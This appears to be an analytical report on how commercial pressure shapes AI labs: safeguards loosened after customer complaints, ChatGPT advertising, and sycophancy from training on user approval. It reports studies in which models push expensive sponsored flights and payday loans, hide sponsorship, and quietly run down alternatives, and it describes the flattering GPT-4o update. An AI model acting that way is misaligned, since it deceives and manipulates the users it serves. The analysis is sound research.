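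Customer demand could explain why labs invested in programming, but so could its usefulness for building AI. thezvi writes that Anthropic claims it will lose to its rivals unless it builds AI that improves itself. A lab that cared only about general AI would therefore also have invested in programming. But it would not have waited for a rival's sales to take off before dropping its other projects, so the timing of OpenAI's change suggests that revenue mattered a lot.

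We can learn more about customers' influence from work that doesn't help AI research. Anthropic is also targeting financial services, healthcare and manufacturing, where the main attraction must be the money. These industries could steer its training towards skills such as reading financial accounts and following medical rules, but so far programming has had a much more visible effect on what the labs build.

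### Do customers pay for generality?

Very few businesses need a model that can do most intellectual work. An insurer that wants to process claims would be just as happy with a program that did only that. Labs sell general models largely because one model can serve insurers, banks and software companies.

Whether a customer needs the most capable model depends a lot on what a mistake costs. A company might choose between a small model that reads invoices for 1 cent each and gets 1% wrong, and a frontier model that costs 10 cents per invoice and gets 0.5% wrong. If a mistake costs $10 to fix, the total cost per invoice is 11 cents with the small model and 15 cents with the frontier model. If a mistake costs $100, the total rises to $1.01 with the small model and 60 cents with the frontier model. The frontier model costs less overall when a mistake costs more than $18.

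Reliability is even more valuable in long tasks. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete 50 steps without an error only about 61% of the time, assuming errors are independent and nobody corrects them. At 99.9% per step, it will do so about 95% of the time. An improvement of this size can determine whether a business uses an agent, even though it would hardly matter in a chatbot.

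Customers pay mostly to have particular work done reliably, and general models are currently a good way to do that. They also handle unusual claims and badly scanned invoices better. But if small or specialised models become reliable enough, customers could move routine work to them. Anthropic acknowledges that customers might switch to cheaper or open-source models.

Evidence on whether businesses get their money's worth is mixed. The consultancy Bain surveyed nearly 1,000 companies and concluded that "the value didn't arrive" after they invested in AI, according to Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026). Bain advises companies on such projects, so it benefits if they think they need help. But Sam Altman called companies' concern about costs "the most fair criticism of AI so far", even though he has good reason to play it down.

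Anthropic's sales suggest the opposite. Its net revenue retention was about 900% in September, which means that for every $100 customers spent a year earlier, the same customers, including those who had cut back or left, were now spending about $900. PitchBook had estimated only 140–170% in June.

The two results can both be true, because a survey counts companies while net revenue retention counts dollars. If 100 customers spend $100,000 each in both years, and another raises its spending from $10 million to $170 million, total spending rises from $20 million to $180 million. Net revenue retention is 900%, though only one customer spends more. Anthropic's growth was broader than this, since the number of customers spending at least $100,000 rose more than twelvefold. Still, a few enthusiastic companies could account for much of the money while a typical company is disappointed.

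Spending doesn't prove a return either. Managers may buy AI because their competitors do, or let staff use it freely and check the cost later. On the other hand, a company that looks only for lower costs will miss gains in the amount or quality of its work. The large customers have probably found AI useful, particularly in programming, where they can check the results, but it is too early to tell for most other office work.

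### Safeguards from the buyer's side

A bank that gives an AI agent access to its payment system wants the agent to follow instructions, keep data private and leave everything else alone. It will pay for that kind of safety. A block on questions about making dangerous viruses mainly protects other people, and the bank notices it only when the agent occasionally refuses a reasonable request.

Some safeguards of the second kind cost a lab almost nothing. The New Republic describes a test by the Center for Countering Digital Hate in which Claude was one of two chatbots out of ten that consistently refused to help plan violent attacks. Few businesses would cancel a contract over such refusals. Safeguards are more likely to drive customers away when harmful and legitimate requests look alike. In cybersecurity, for example, the person looking for a weakness in a network may be its owner.

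Anthropic released its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models in June 2026 with several unpopular safeguards, and changed each of them after complaints:

| Safeguard at release | Complaint | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 silently gave some requests about advanced AI development to a weaker model | Users could not see when this happened, and it would slow AI development | Anthropic made the safeguard visible within days |
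| Filters sent some biology, medical and cybersecurity requests to more restricted responses | Too many refusals of legitimate work | In September, 85% fewer interventions in biology and medicine, and about 60% fewer per session in cybersecurity for some users |
| Anthropic kept all prompts and responses for 30 days | Businesses expected it to keep nothing | From November, businesses could store the data themselves |

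Fortune (2026) reported the first change, and Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reported the second. Axios suggested that Anthropic was being commercially friendly before its listing, but the 85% drop in interventions could also come from a filter that is better at distinguishing a doctor from a poisoner, which would make nobody less safe. Or Anthropic may have let more doubtful requests through. Customers would be equally pleased either way, because they notice only the refusals. An outsider would need to know how many dangerous requests each filter misses to tell which explanation is right.

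The data policy is a clearer case of a lab accepting a commercial risk for safety and then looking for a way to avoid it. Anthropic wanted the records to spot new kinds of cyberattack, but it admitted in June that the policy would pose "real risks to our business success (especially if competitors do not follow)", Metz reports in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*. OpenAI offers to keep no data for eligible customers of its most advanced models.

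*Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* (Bonifacic, 2026) reports that the new system lets businesses keep prompts and responses on their own servers and that they hold the encryption keys. Anthropic's software scans the stored records from time to time for signs of a sophisticated attack. If it finds any, the customer receives an alert with the details and decides what to do. Anthropic also receives an alert but can't read the records.

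More than 100 customers, including investment banks and law firms, helped Anthropic develop this system. It still serves most of the original purpose when an intruder is using an honest customer's account. It works less well if the customer, or an employee who handles the alerts, is responsible for the attack, whereas the old policy let Anthropic investigate for itself.

Anthropic's growth slowed after the June release. Revenue rose by about $6.9 billion from the first quarter to the second, but by only about $5.3 billion from the second to the third. thezvi thinks the data policy contributed, but also mentions several unpopular Claude models, strong competition from OpenAI's Astra and a possible summer lull. Nobody outside the company can separate these causes. Anthropic had little room to lose sales, since its operating margin fell from 8% in the second quarter to minus 3% in the third.

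Safeguards can also reduce sales by delaying a model. Anthropic postponed the main training of a new model for more than a month to improve its protection against theft, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026). The company warned investors that such pauses could delay revenue and leave it behind its competitors, and that safety measures "could slow our capability gains". Companies list even unlikely risks in a prospectus, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so these warnings don't establish how much revenue Anthropic expects to lose.

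OpenAI has accepted some of the same drawbacks. It limited Astra's strongest cybersecurity abilities to trusted testers, and warned other users that safeguards might flag legitimate activity as misuse and slow, pause or stop their tasks. These interruptions are a bigger problem for agents than for chatbots. If a safeguard has a 0.1% chance of wrongly interrupting each step, a task of 200 steps has an 18% chance of at least one interruption. As labs sell longer tasks, customers will probably press them harder to reduce false alarms.

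### The Pentagon tries to change the terms

Most customers who dislike a lab's limits can only complain or leave, but the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, could do more. Anthropic refused to let the department use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that select and attack targets without human involvement. The department wanted to be free to use Claude for any lawful purpose and objected to a supplier deciding which military uses were acceptable.

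Anthropic did not give way, and in February 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its models. The department designated the company a supply-chain risk to national security, according to Reuters' *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). Anthropic challenged the designation in court. Within hours of the president's order, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department, which it said included similar limits.

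The contract was worth up to $200 million, less than four days of Anthropic's revenue in the first quarter of 2026. Anthropic could have lost an ordinary customer of that size without much difficulty. The Pentagon's designation was more threatening because it could lead defence contractors and other businesses to avoid Claude as well.

The government showed in June that it could do much more, when the Commerce Department restricted exports of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, barring foreign nationals from using them. Anthropic switched both models off for every customer to make sure it complied. Fortune (2026) treated this as part of the same feud, though the Commerce Department's motive may have been different. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, posted that his department had expelled Anthropic "forever" and had been right to do so. The government later lifted the restrictions, and Anthropic restored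 the models.

Anthropic now warns investors about such actions in its prospectus, and *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) lists the Pentagon among the notable risks there. The company says it may lose material revenue and that commercial customers may see it less favourably. There is little sign of this in its sales, which more than doubled in the quarter after the designation. Some businesses may have stayed away, but many more were buying. A lab that depended on federal contracts would have found it much harder to refuse the Pentagon.

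## What changes when an AI assistant carries advertising?

Most people who use ChatGPT pay nothing for it, and since February 2026 OpenAI has shown many of them adverts. They are now a bit like shoppers taking advice from a sales assistant on commission, in that someone else is paying for the advice, though it may still be good.

OpenAI keeps adverts separate from ChatGPT's answers, and there is no public evidence that advertisers have changed what ChatGPT recommends. But experiments suggest that they easily could, because most models tested will promote a sponsor's product when their instructions encourage it, and people seldom notice. Advertisers' influence therefore depends heavily on the instructions companies give their models.

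### From "last resort" to $2 billion

In 2024 Sam Altman called adverts in ChatGPT a "last resort", according to *Another OpenAI Researcher Just Quit in Disgust* (Tangermann). By late 2025 OpenAI was developing them. Altman paused the work on 2 December as part of a "code red", because Google's Gemini was overtaking ChatGPT on some tests and he wanted staff to improve the product first (PPC Land, 2026). About six weeks later, on 16 January 2026, OpenAI announced its advertising test, two days after Google had said it had no current plans for adverts in the Gemini app (Goldman, 2026, *ChatGPT tests ads as a new era of AI begins*).

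OpenAI showed its first adverts on 9 February, to American adults on the free plan and the $8-a-month Go plan. It charged about $60 per thousand showings, more than three times the usual price on Meta's platforms, and required advertisers to commit at least $200,000. It showed very few adverts at first. The search analysis firm Adthena tried more than 500 prompts that month and found adverts in about 0.8% of the responses.

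The business then grew quickly. The table combines PPC Land's figures for March with those in OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026), CNA's *OpenAI expands ChatGPT ads to 26 more countries* and EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026).

| 2026 | Run rate | Advertisers | Countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late March | $100 million | More than 600 | 1 |
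| End of August | $1 billion | Tens of thousands | More than 40 |
| November, before the holiday sales | $2 billion | More than 100,000 | 89 |
| 30 November | $3 billion | More than 100,000 | About 90 |

The last run rate is much less reliable than the others. According to 聯合新聞網's *OpenAI年化營收怎麼算？*, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, calculated it from a single day, Cyber Monday, which is one of the busiest of the year for online shops. Friar said she didn't want to oversell it. The $2 billion figure is a better guide to an ordinary week.

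Reports differ on how much advertising revenue OpenAI was aiming for in 2026. PPC Land describes leaked documents that projected $1 billion in 2026 and $25 billion by 2029. In MediaPost's *ChatGPT Ads Reaches $1B* (2026), Nate Elliott, an analyst at the research firm Emarketer, gives a 2026 target of $2.5 billion and calls it nearly impossible to meet. If the run rate rose steadily between the dates in the table and stays between $2 billion and $3 billion in December, adverts will bring in roughly $0.8–1 billion this year, close to the lower figure and far below the higher one.

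Advertising still brings in only about 5% of OpenAI's revenue, based on a run rate of $2 billion and the third-quarter total in Sostav's *Выручка OpenAI в третьем квартале составила $10 млрд*. Advertising revenue would have to grow more than twelvefold to reach $25 billion. OpenAI's behaviour this year is therefore only limited evidence of how it would behave if it depended on advertisers.

### OpenAI's rules

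The main rules come from OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026). Some are easy for an outsider to check and others are nearly impossible.

| Rule | Can outsiders check it? |
|---|---|
| Adverts carry a label and sit apart from the answer | Yes, by looking |
| Plus, Pro and business plans have no adverts | Yes |
| No adverts near sensitive topics such as health, mental health and politics | Mostly, by asking many questions about them |
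| No adverts for people who say they are under 18, or whom OpenAI predicts to be | Only for those who give their age. The prediction's error rate is not public |
| Advertisers see totals, such as views and clicks, and never the chats | Partly, because advertisers know what they receive |
| Adverts do not influence answers | Only if the influence is large |

The last rule matters most. To test whether OpenAI follows it, researchers could record how often ChatGPT recommends a company before and after it starts advertising, and compare the change with that for similar companies that don't advertise. This would be better than asking the same questions from a free account and a paid one without adverts, because the answers would match if OpenAI used the same biased model for both.

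Detecting whether advertising has changed ChatGPT's recommendations would take a lot of questions, because its answers vary from one attempt to the next. If it recommends a brand of tent 30% of the time, a researcher would need about 3,800 answers from before the advertising began and as many from afterwards to have a good chance of detecting a rise to 33%. Even a rise that small could be worth a great deal to the tent maker.

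The privacy rule limits only what advertisers learn from OpenAI. OpenAI itself uses the current conversation to choose adverts and, depending on the country and the user's settings, past chats too. Advertisers can also install a "pixel", code on their own websites that sends OpenAI data on what visitors do there, so OpenAI can see both what someone asked and what they bought.

When a user clicks on an advert that appears only in conversations about divorce, the advertiser also learns what that user has been discussing. OpenAI has promised guardrails against very narrow targeting, which would reduce this problem. Its rule on sensitive topics governs where adverts appear, but the announcement leaves open whether a chat about an illness could affect which adverts appear in a different conversation a week later.

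Users can turn off personalisation and delete their advertising data. Those on the free plan can also refuse adverts if they accept fewer messages a day.

### What other companies do

Google already shows adverts in AI Overviews and AI Mode, its two forms of AI search, but not so far in the Gemini app. Google DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, said in January 2026 that there were no plans to add them to Gemini, according to *Google planea anuncios en Gemini con datos de chats* (Dergarabedian, 2026). In December, reporters at the Bureau of Investigative Journalism found a DeepMind job listing for work on Gemini adverts based on people's conversations, according to *Google Gemini, in arrivo la pubblicità basata sulle conversazioni* (Dosi, 2026). By default, Google does not currently use Gemini chats to target adverts. Google is clearly considering adverts in Gemini, though companies sometimes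 advertise jobs for products they never launch.

In March Google said that people who connected apps such as Gmail to AI Mode would not see adverts there, though it warned that adverts would probably come. It has since begun testing them, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Ads Coming To AI Mode With Personal Intelligence*. Google's help page promises that adverts "will not be based directly" on anyone's inbox, but this leaves room for indirect use. AI Mode may draw summaries and inferences from the inbox to answer questions, and Google may use those to choose adverts. Google excludes sensitive categories such as health and religion.

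Under a policy announced in October 2025, Meta uses what people say to its Meta AI assistant to help choose the posts and adverts they see on Facebook and Instagram, except in some regions and on some sensitive subjects. Someone who asks Meta AI about hiking might see adverts for boots on Instagram, with no sign that the conversation prompted them. These adverts do not change the assistant's answers, but they give Meta a reason to want people to tell the assistant more.

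Microsoft put adverts in its Bing chatbot, the forerunner of Copilot, in 2023. In November 2024, Perplexity began selling sponsored follow-up questions, which let a company suggest what the user might ask next. Musk told advertisers in August 2025 that he planned to put adverts in the answers of Grok, xAI's chatbot.

Anthropic promised in February 2026 to keep Claude free of adverts on every plan, and bought Super Bowl commercials that attacked OpenAI's decision to run them. Altman called the commercials "dishonest" and argued that adverts let OpenAI serve people who can't afford a subscription. Anthropic sells mainly to businesses, so its promise costs it little, and much less than the same promise would cost OpenAI.

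### An old conflict of interest

Google's founders, Brin and Page, described the basic problem in 1998, before they had any advertisers. They presented a prototype of Google in *The Anatomy of a Large-Scale Hypertextual Web Search Engine*, and argued in an appendix against funding search engines with adverts because they expected such engines to favour advertisers over the people searching. When someone searched their prototype for "cellular phone", the top result was a study of the dangers of phoning while driving. A company that sold adverts to phone makers would have struggled to defend that result to them.

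They also pointed out that a search engine could give friendly companies a small boost that would be very hard to detect. People would need adverts less if a search engine found exactly what they wanted, so an advertising business has some reason not to make its results too good.

Google started selling adverts two years later and people kept using it, so any bias in the results wasn't bad enough to drive them away, though that is a fairly low standard. The risk is greater with a chatbot because it usually gives one answer instead of ten links, and people often tell it much more about themselves than they would type into a search box. Advertisers' money can affect an assistant in four ways.

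The most obvious is an altered answer. The assistant recommends a worse tent because its maker paid. OpenAI's rules forbid this.

An assistant can also favour a sponsor by choosing what to mention, even if everything it writes is true. It might leave out a cheaper tent, or give it half a line after a glowing paragraph about the sponsor's. It can steer shoppers with its questions too. Opening with "How much weight can you carry?" rather than a question about budget will lead the conversation towards light, expensive tents. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) tests this kind of influence with simulated shoppers, so it illustrates the mechanism but doesn't measure its effect on real people.

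Advertising can also change how a company uses what people tell its assistant. People mention their debts, health and relationships, and the company can use this information to choose adverts without changing the assistant's answers. This may make the adverts more useful, but they may also reach people when they are least able to resist. For example, someone might see an advert for a loan the day after losing a job.

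Finally, a company can design its product to make room for adverts. Google has introduced "multi-turn ads", which can appear at several points in one conversation as the user adds detail, according to *Google anunță și mai multe reclame în motorul de căutare*. Questions in AI Mode are about three times as long as ordinary searches, which gives Google more information for matching adverts to users. Google also plans to put sponsored recommendations inside AI-generated answers, according to Business Today's *Google’s Search growth slips to 12%*. If Google builds these, users will have to rely mostly on labels to tell adverts from answers.

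*Monetizing Intelligence* (2026) analyses a monopolist that chooses how good its AI is on each plan, how many adverts to show and what to charge. In the model, adverts make the assistant less useful, but a more capable assistant makes adverts more valuable. The company therefore has reason to give free users a good assistant and to make the adverts annoying enough that some people pay to avoid them. OpenAI can keep its promise about independent answers and still have many choices about how it uses people's disclosures and designs the product, including its plans and prices.

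### What models do when a sponsor is involved

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, tested 23 models as assistants on a flight-booking site. The instructions encouraged each model to favour certain airlines but left the decision to the model. Each model then had to recommend either a sponsored flight or a similar one at roughly half the price. Eighteen of the 23 recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time.

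| Model | Recommended the expensive sponsored flight |
|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 83% |
| Qwen 3 Next | 70% |
| GPT-5.1 | 50% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 28% |

The models were more likely to recommend the expensive flight to customers who seemed well off (64%) than to those who seemed poor (49%). When a customer asked to book with an airline that wasn't a sponsor, Wu and colleagues found no false statements about either flight. But when models brought up a sponsored alternative, they failed to make the sponsorship clear about 65% of the time. Claude 4.5 Opus, which favoured the sponsor least in the first test, failed to make it clear in nearly every case. Some of the paper's figures differ between its text and its tables, including how often Claude brought up the alternative, so the exact percentages may be unreliable.

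*Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) repeated the tests on two older OpenAI models and ten open-weight models, which anyone can download. The open-weight models recommended the sponsored flight 47% of the time on average, according to an AI model that judged the replies. The figure rose to 65% and 71% when two other AI models judged the same replies. The general result holds up, but small differences between models may not mean much.

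In one of their tests, raising the site's commission from 1% to 20% changed GPT-3.5's recommendations by at most seven percentage points, while raising the customer's wealth from $500 to $200,000 changed them by about 80 percentage points. The model seems to have followed the site's hint about what to recommend unless the customer obviously couldn't afford it, but it wasn't maximizing the site's earnings.

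When the user described money troubles and the sponsors were payday lenders, whose short-term loans can be very expensive, both OpenAI models promoted a lender in all 200 trials. The open-weight models did so in 96% of theirs. In a similar test, Wu and colleagues found a rate of 71% for the newer GPT-5.1.

Maier and colleagues also looked for a defence that ordinary users could use. Asking the model to list every flight in a neutral table and then pick the cheapest acceptable one cut sponsored recommendations from 47% to 1% in the open-weight models. They credit the table, but they also asked the model to choose on price. Without a table, asking it to pick the cheapest acceptable flight and not discuss sponsorship cut the rate to 2.4%, so the table may have added very little. Neither request would help someone who wants good advice about something other than price, and the researchers didn't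 test either on the payday loans.

The researchers wrote the instructions themselves, so these results aren't evidence of what OpenAI or Google does. A company that leaves sponsors out of its model's instructions would avoid most of the problem. But the tests do show that a company can't rely on the model to refuse such instructions. Adding an instruction to put customers first may not be enough either. In Maier and colleagues' test, this reduced GPT-4o's sponsored recommendations from 45% to 26%, but Wu and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 often still recommended the sponsor more than 90% of the time.

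### Do people notice?

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports the most informative experiment, because it involved real people. The researchers asked 2,012 regular eBook readers to choose a book from a large catalogue and told them they would receive it. Some used a search page and others a chatbot running on one of five recent models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. The researchers randomly chose a fifth of the books to be "sponsored", so about 20% of people would have picked one by chance.

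| What people used | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade subtly | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Each person's detection score is the share of the books they named as promoted that were actually sponsored. Anyone who noticed no bias scored zero. Only 22% of people who used the ordinary persuasive chatbot noticed any bias.

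Putting sponsored books first in a chat had little effect compared with the search page, and the difference could easily be chance. Telling the model to sell the books had a very large effect. This supports OpenAI's decision to keep adverts separate from answers, provided it does so in practice. The business-sponsored agents that OpenAI began testing in September are also worth watching, because an agent that works for a shop might behave more like the persuasive chatbot than a labelled advert, depending on its instructions.

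The persuasive models promoted sponsored books mostly by making the alternatives look worse. They added doubts and warnings to the descriptions of other books, or described them briefly and flatly. Descriptions of sponsored books were 67 words longer on average. A reader who sees only one conversation would find this bias very hard to spot.

Labels seem to have helped less than one would hope, though the experiment doesn't show that they are useless. The drop from 61.2% to 55.5% wasn't statistically significant, but the data are compatible with both no drop and a drop of about 12 points. The two groups also took part in separate rounds a few weeks apart. People may have read the label and still trusted the argument next to it.

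The experiment measured how much a chatbot can influence people's choices, not how much harm it does. The sponsored books were chosen at random, so they were no worse on average than the others, and people weren't spending their own money. After choosing, people could take $1 instead of the book, and those who had used a persuasive chatbot kept the book about as often as everyone else. Someone choosing a mortgage has much more to lose, but may also check more carefully.

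People are unlikely to detect sponsorship through a general fall in quality either. *Ads that Talk Back* (2024) found that instructing models to include adverts in their answers lowered the models' scores by only about 2% on some standard tests. Labelling an advert inside an answer may also make it read less smoothly and feel intrusive, which is the concern behind *LLMAdBench* (2026), a collection of people's preferences about adverts in AI answers. A company that asked only which version users preferred might therefore be tempted to make its labels less visible.

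### The case for adverts

OpenAI's main defence of adverts is that they pay for free access. The argument is serious because a $20 monthly subscription is expensive in much of the world, and a free assistant can be very useful to someone with no other source of advice.

So far, though, adverts cover only a small part of the cost of free users, and OpenAI's investors still cover most of it. ChatGPT has more than a billion weekly users, so an advertising run rate of $2 billion is less than $2 per user a year. At the half a cent per short answer assumed earlier, that would pay for about one answer a day, with nothing left for training models or paying staff.

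Adverts could pay for more of ChatGPT without appearing under most answers. At $60 per thousand showings, each advert earns six cents, so one under every twelfth answer would cover the assumed computing cost of all twelve. At $15, OpenAI would need one under every third answer. The price has probably fallen since OpenAI let small businesses advertise, and some advertisers are unhappy with the results. Peter Jaffray, a Canadian marketer, told MediaPost that a small campaign had been inexpensive but had produced no interested customers, while another advertising buyer reported that ChatGPT now had a higher click rate than Meta or Google. Disappointed advertisers will want either more adverts for their money or adverts that work better. OpenAI said in August that it would explore "more native ways" for businesses to reach users. In advertising, "native" usually means that an advert resembles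 the content around it.

The other defence is that users would leave an assistant they didn't trust. OpenAI reported in March that adverts had had no effect on its measures of trust and that few people dismissed the adverts, but it hasn't published the measures. Users can switch to competitors like Claude if they see too many adverts or misleading labels, but they won't leave because of a bias they don't notice, and most people in Salvi and colleagues' experiment didn't notice any.

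A company that secretly used its assistant to sell would still risk exposure. When Salvi and colleagues told people which books were sponsored, the share who wanted to keep their book fell by about five percentage points among those who had talked to a persuasive chatbot and about one point among those who had used the search page. An assistant may lose more trust than a search engine if users discover that it has been selling to them. Fear of exposure probably does more to keep answers honest than users' vigilance, and it works best when many employees know the rules and could report a breach.

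Zoë Hitzig, a researcher who had spent two years helping to shape OpenAI's safety policies and how it built and priced its models, resigned on the day the adverts launched, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI researcher quits over slippery slope of ChatGPT ads* (2026). She objects that an advertising business built on what people have told ChatGPT about their medical fears, relationships and religious beliefs could manipulate them, as The Decoder's *OpenAI researcher quit over ads because she doesn't trust her former employer* explains. She accepts that models are expensive to run and doesn't think adverts are wrong in themselves. She expected the first adverts to follow OpenAI's rules, but worried that an advertising business, especially one preparing for a stock-market listing, would have strong incentives to break them later.

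Ten months later, OpenAI has kept the wording of its main promises, and nobody has publicly shown that it broke them. It has also postponed the listing, which removes some of the pressure for now. But its advertising system has grown a lot. Advertisers now have pixels, bidding that aims for sales instead of views, and custom audiences, which are usually uploaded lists of their existing customers. Hitzig's prediction was about what happens once a company depends on advertising money, and OpenAI doesn't yet, since ads bring in only 5% of its revenue.

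Congress could make some of the promises binding. Senator Edward Markey has questioned seven AI companies about their advertising safeguards and introduced a bill that would ban chatbot adverts to minors. OpenAI already says it doesn't show adverts to people it believes are under 18, so the bill would change little for OpenAI if its age prediction works well.

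## Does the pursuit of usage change how models are trained?

In April 2025, ten months before ChatGPT carried its first advert, OpenAI released an update that flattered people so heavily that the company withdrew it within days. Test users had liked it and come back more often. A company can therefore have a reason to please its users too much even without advertisers, although adverts may strengthen that reason.

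Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell users what pleases them instead of what is accurate or useful. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes a sycophantic model as one that "single-mindedly" pursues human approval. Agreement alone isn't sycophancy, because a model should agree with people who are right.

### From a thumbs-up to a trained habit

After a model has learned from a large amount of text, a lab trains it further to behave like an assistant. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this works for ChatGPT. The model writes answers to a prompt, and the lab scores each answer using several "reward signals", such as whether it is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. Training then makes the model more likely to write answers like the high-scoring ones.

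Usage can affect training at two points. Users' ratings can become one of the reward signals, so the model learns directly from what people approve of. The lab can also build several versions of a model, try them on small groups of users and release the version that people return to most. If a lab chooses one update after another this way, the result will be similar to training the model to bring people back, even though the lab never did so directly.

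Suppose 100 people each tell a chatbot something they believe, and 30 of them are wrong. A candid model confirms the 70 true beliefs and corrects the 30 false ones, while an agreeable model confirms all 100, so its accuracy is 70%. If 90% of people give a thumbs-up when the model agrees with them and 50% do when it corrects them, the candid model gets 78 thumbs-ups and the agreeable one gets 90. Training on thumbs-ups would then make the model less accurate.

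Some people will notice the mistake before they rate the answer. If everyone who notices withholds their thumbs-up, the candid model wins when more than 44% of the 30 notice. A programmer often finds out within seconds that code doesn't work, but someone who asked whether to leave a job may not know for a year whether the advice was wrong.

Researchers expected this problem before ChatGPT existed. One warned of "sycophant models" in 2021, and Anthropic had built a test for sycophancy by 2022, according to *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees.

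### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI trained GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model in early 2025, partly on users' choices between pairs of answers. ChatGPT collected millions of these choices a day. Staff called the method "local user preference optimization", according to the Wall Street Journal's *Sam Altman’s Sprint to Correct OpenAI’s Direction and Fend Off Google*. Early versions that relied heavily on these choices improved little on OpenAI's own tests of science and reasoning, so the method seems to have made the model more popular but not much more capable.

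By April 2025, the share of people who returned each day or week had become an important measure for the ChatGPT team. For that month's update, engineers built many versions of GPT-4o and tested a handful on users. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred answers from one version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to return to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH was too eager to validate people and keep them talking. OpenAI released it anyway, completing the rollout on 25 April.

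Users complained at once. When one mockingly proposed a café serving soggy cereal, ChatGPT replied that the idea "has potential". OpenAI changed the model's instructions on the night of 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

In its first explanation, OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback", according to *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a post on its user forum. In a longer account on 2 May, the company listed several changes, including a new reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and better use of ChatGPT's memory of past conversations. OpenAI believed that these changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, had together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy under control.

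OpenAI hasn't published the weights it used, but made-up ones show how this could happen. Suppose a correction scores 10 on the main signal and 5 on user approval, while flattery scores 6 and 9. If the main signal counts for 70% of the total, the correction scores higher, 8.5 to 6.9. If it counts for 40%, flattery scores higher, 7.8 to 7.

The two accounts differ on what OpenAI knew before the release. OpenAI wrote that its testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, though some thought the model "felt" slightly off. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the tone team had created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. If they are right, OpenAI knew about the flaw but gave more weight to the user tests. OpenAI accepts that it launched the model because of positive signals from users, and that this was the wrong decision. Its pre-release checks did not include a test for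 sycophancy.

The rollback didn't remove the problem either, because OpenAI returned to a version from late March that Altman also considered too sycophantic. OpenAI chose that version to keep its gains in maths, science and programming.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. Cases collected by journalists can't establish how often such crises happen or how many would have happened anyway. OpenAI's own research with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found that the people who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average, but this may be partly because unhappy people use it more.

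### When users want the old model back

In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which validated people less and was better at resisting delusional ideas. Some users protested that the new model was colder and that they had lost a friend. OpenAI brought GPT-4o back for paying subscribers within days and didn't retire it from ChatGPT until February 2026.

The protesters were probably a small minority. After the release, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. But with 800 million weekly users, that is 1.2 million people, and some of them would pay to keep the model they liked.

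Many of these users may have missed GPT-4o's warmth rather than its flattery. A warm assistant could in principle still correct people, but warmth and flattery seem hard to separate in practice. *Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy* (2026) cites research by Ibrahim and colleagues in which models trained to be warm became more sycophantic and less reliable. Users who ask for a friendlier assistant may therefore get a less truthful one, and another study the paper cites found that users seldom notice the sycophancy.

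In October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" because of competition. He told staff that the safer model wasn't connecting with users, and the accompanying memo set a goal of raising daily users by 5% by the end of the year. By the end of November, people could choose a personality for ChatGPT, such as "friendly" or "candid". The new personalities weren't necessarily a response to that goal, but the goal shows that OpenAI still cared a great deal about usage after the April episode.

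### How strongly do ratings favour flattery?

In *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta looked for the same preference in public collections of human ratings, which labs can use for training. They used an AI model to grade how agreeable each answer was and whether the user's claim deserved agreement. The gap in the table is how much more often people preferred the more agreeable answer than the less agreeable one.

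| Collection | Who rated the answers | Preferred answer was more agreeable | Less agreeable | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (Anthropic) | Paid workers playing the user | 35.5% | 24.9% | 10.6 points |
| Chatbot Arena | Real users of a public website | 28.4% | 19.8% | 8.6 points |
| Community Alignment | Paid raters in five countries | 15.8% | 14.3% | 1.5 points |

The preference for agreeable answers is weak overall, and much of it comes from cases where the user was right. But it can be strong when agreement does harm. When Chatbot Arena users made an unjustified moral claim about a dispute, the gap in favor of the more agreeable answer was 23.4 points. In Community Alignment, raters slightly preferred the less agreeable answer to such claims. The preference seems to depend a lot on how a company collects ratings and from whom.

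These collections contain one-off judgements of answers, whereas ChatGPT's signals come from people who know the product and may use it again. So Bhattacharjee and colleagues' results don't rule out OpenAI's explanation of the April update. Training can also turn a weak preference into a strong tendency in the model, because it repeatedly rewards the preferred kind of answer.

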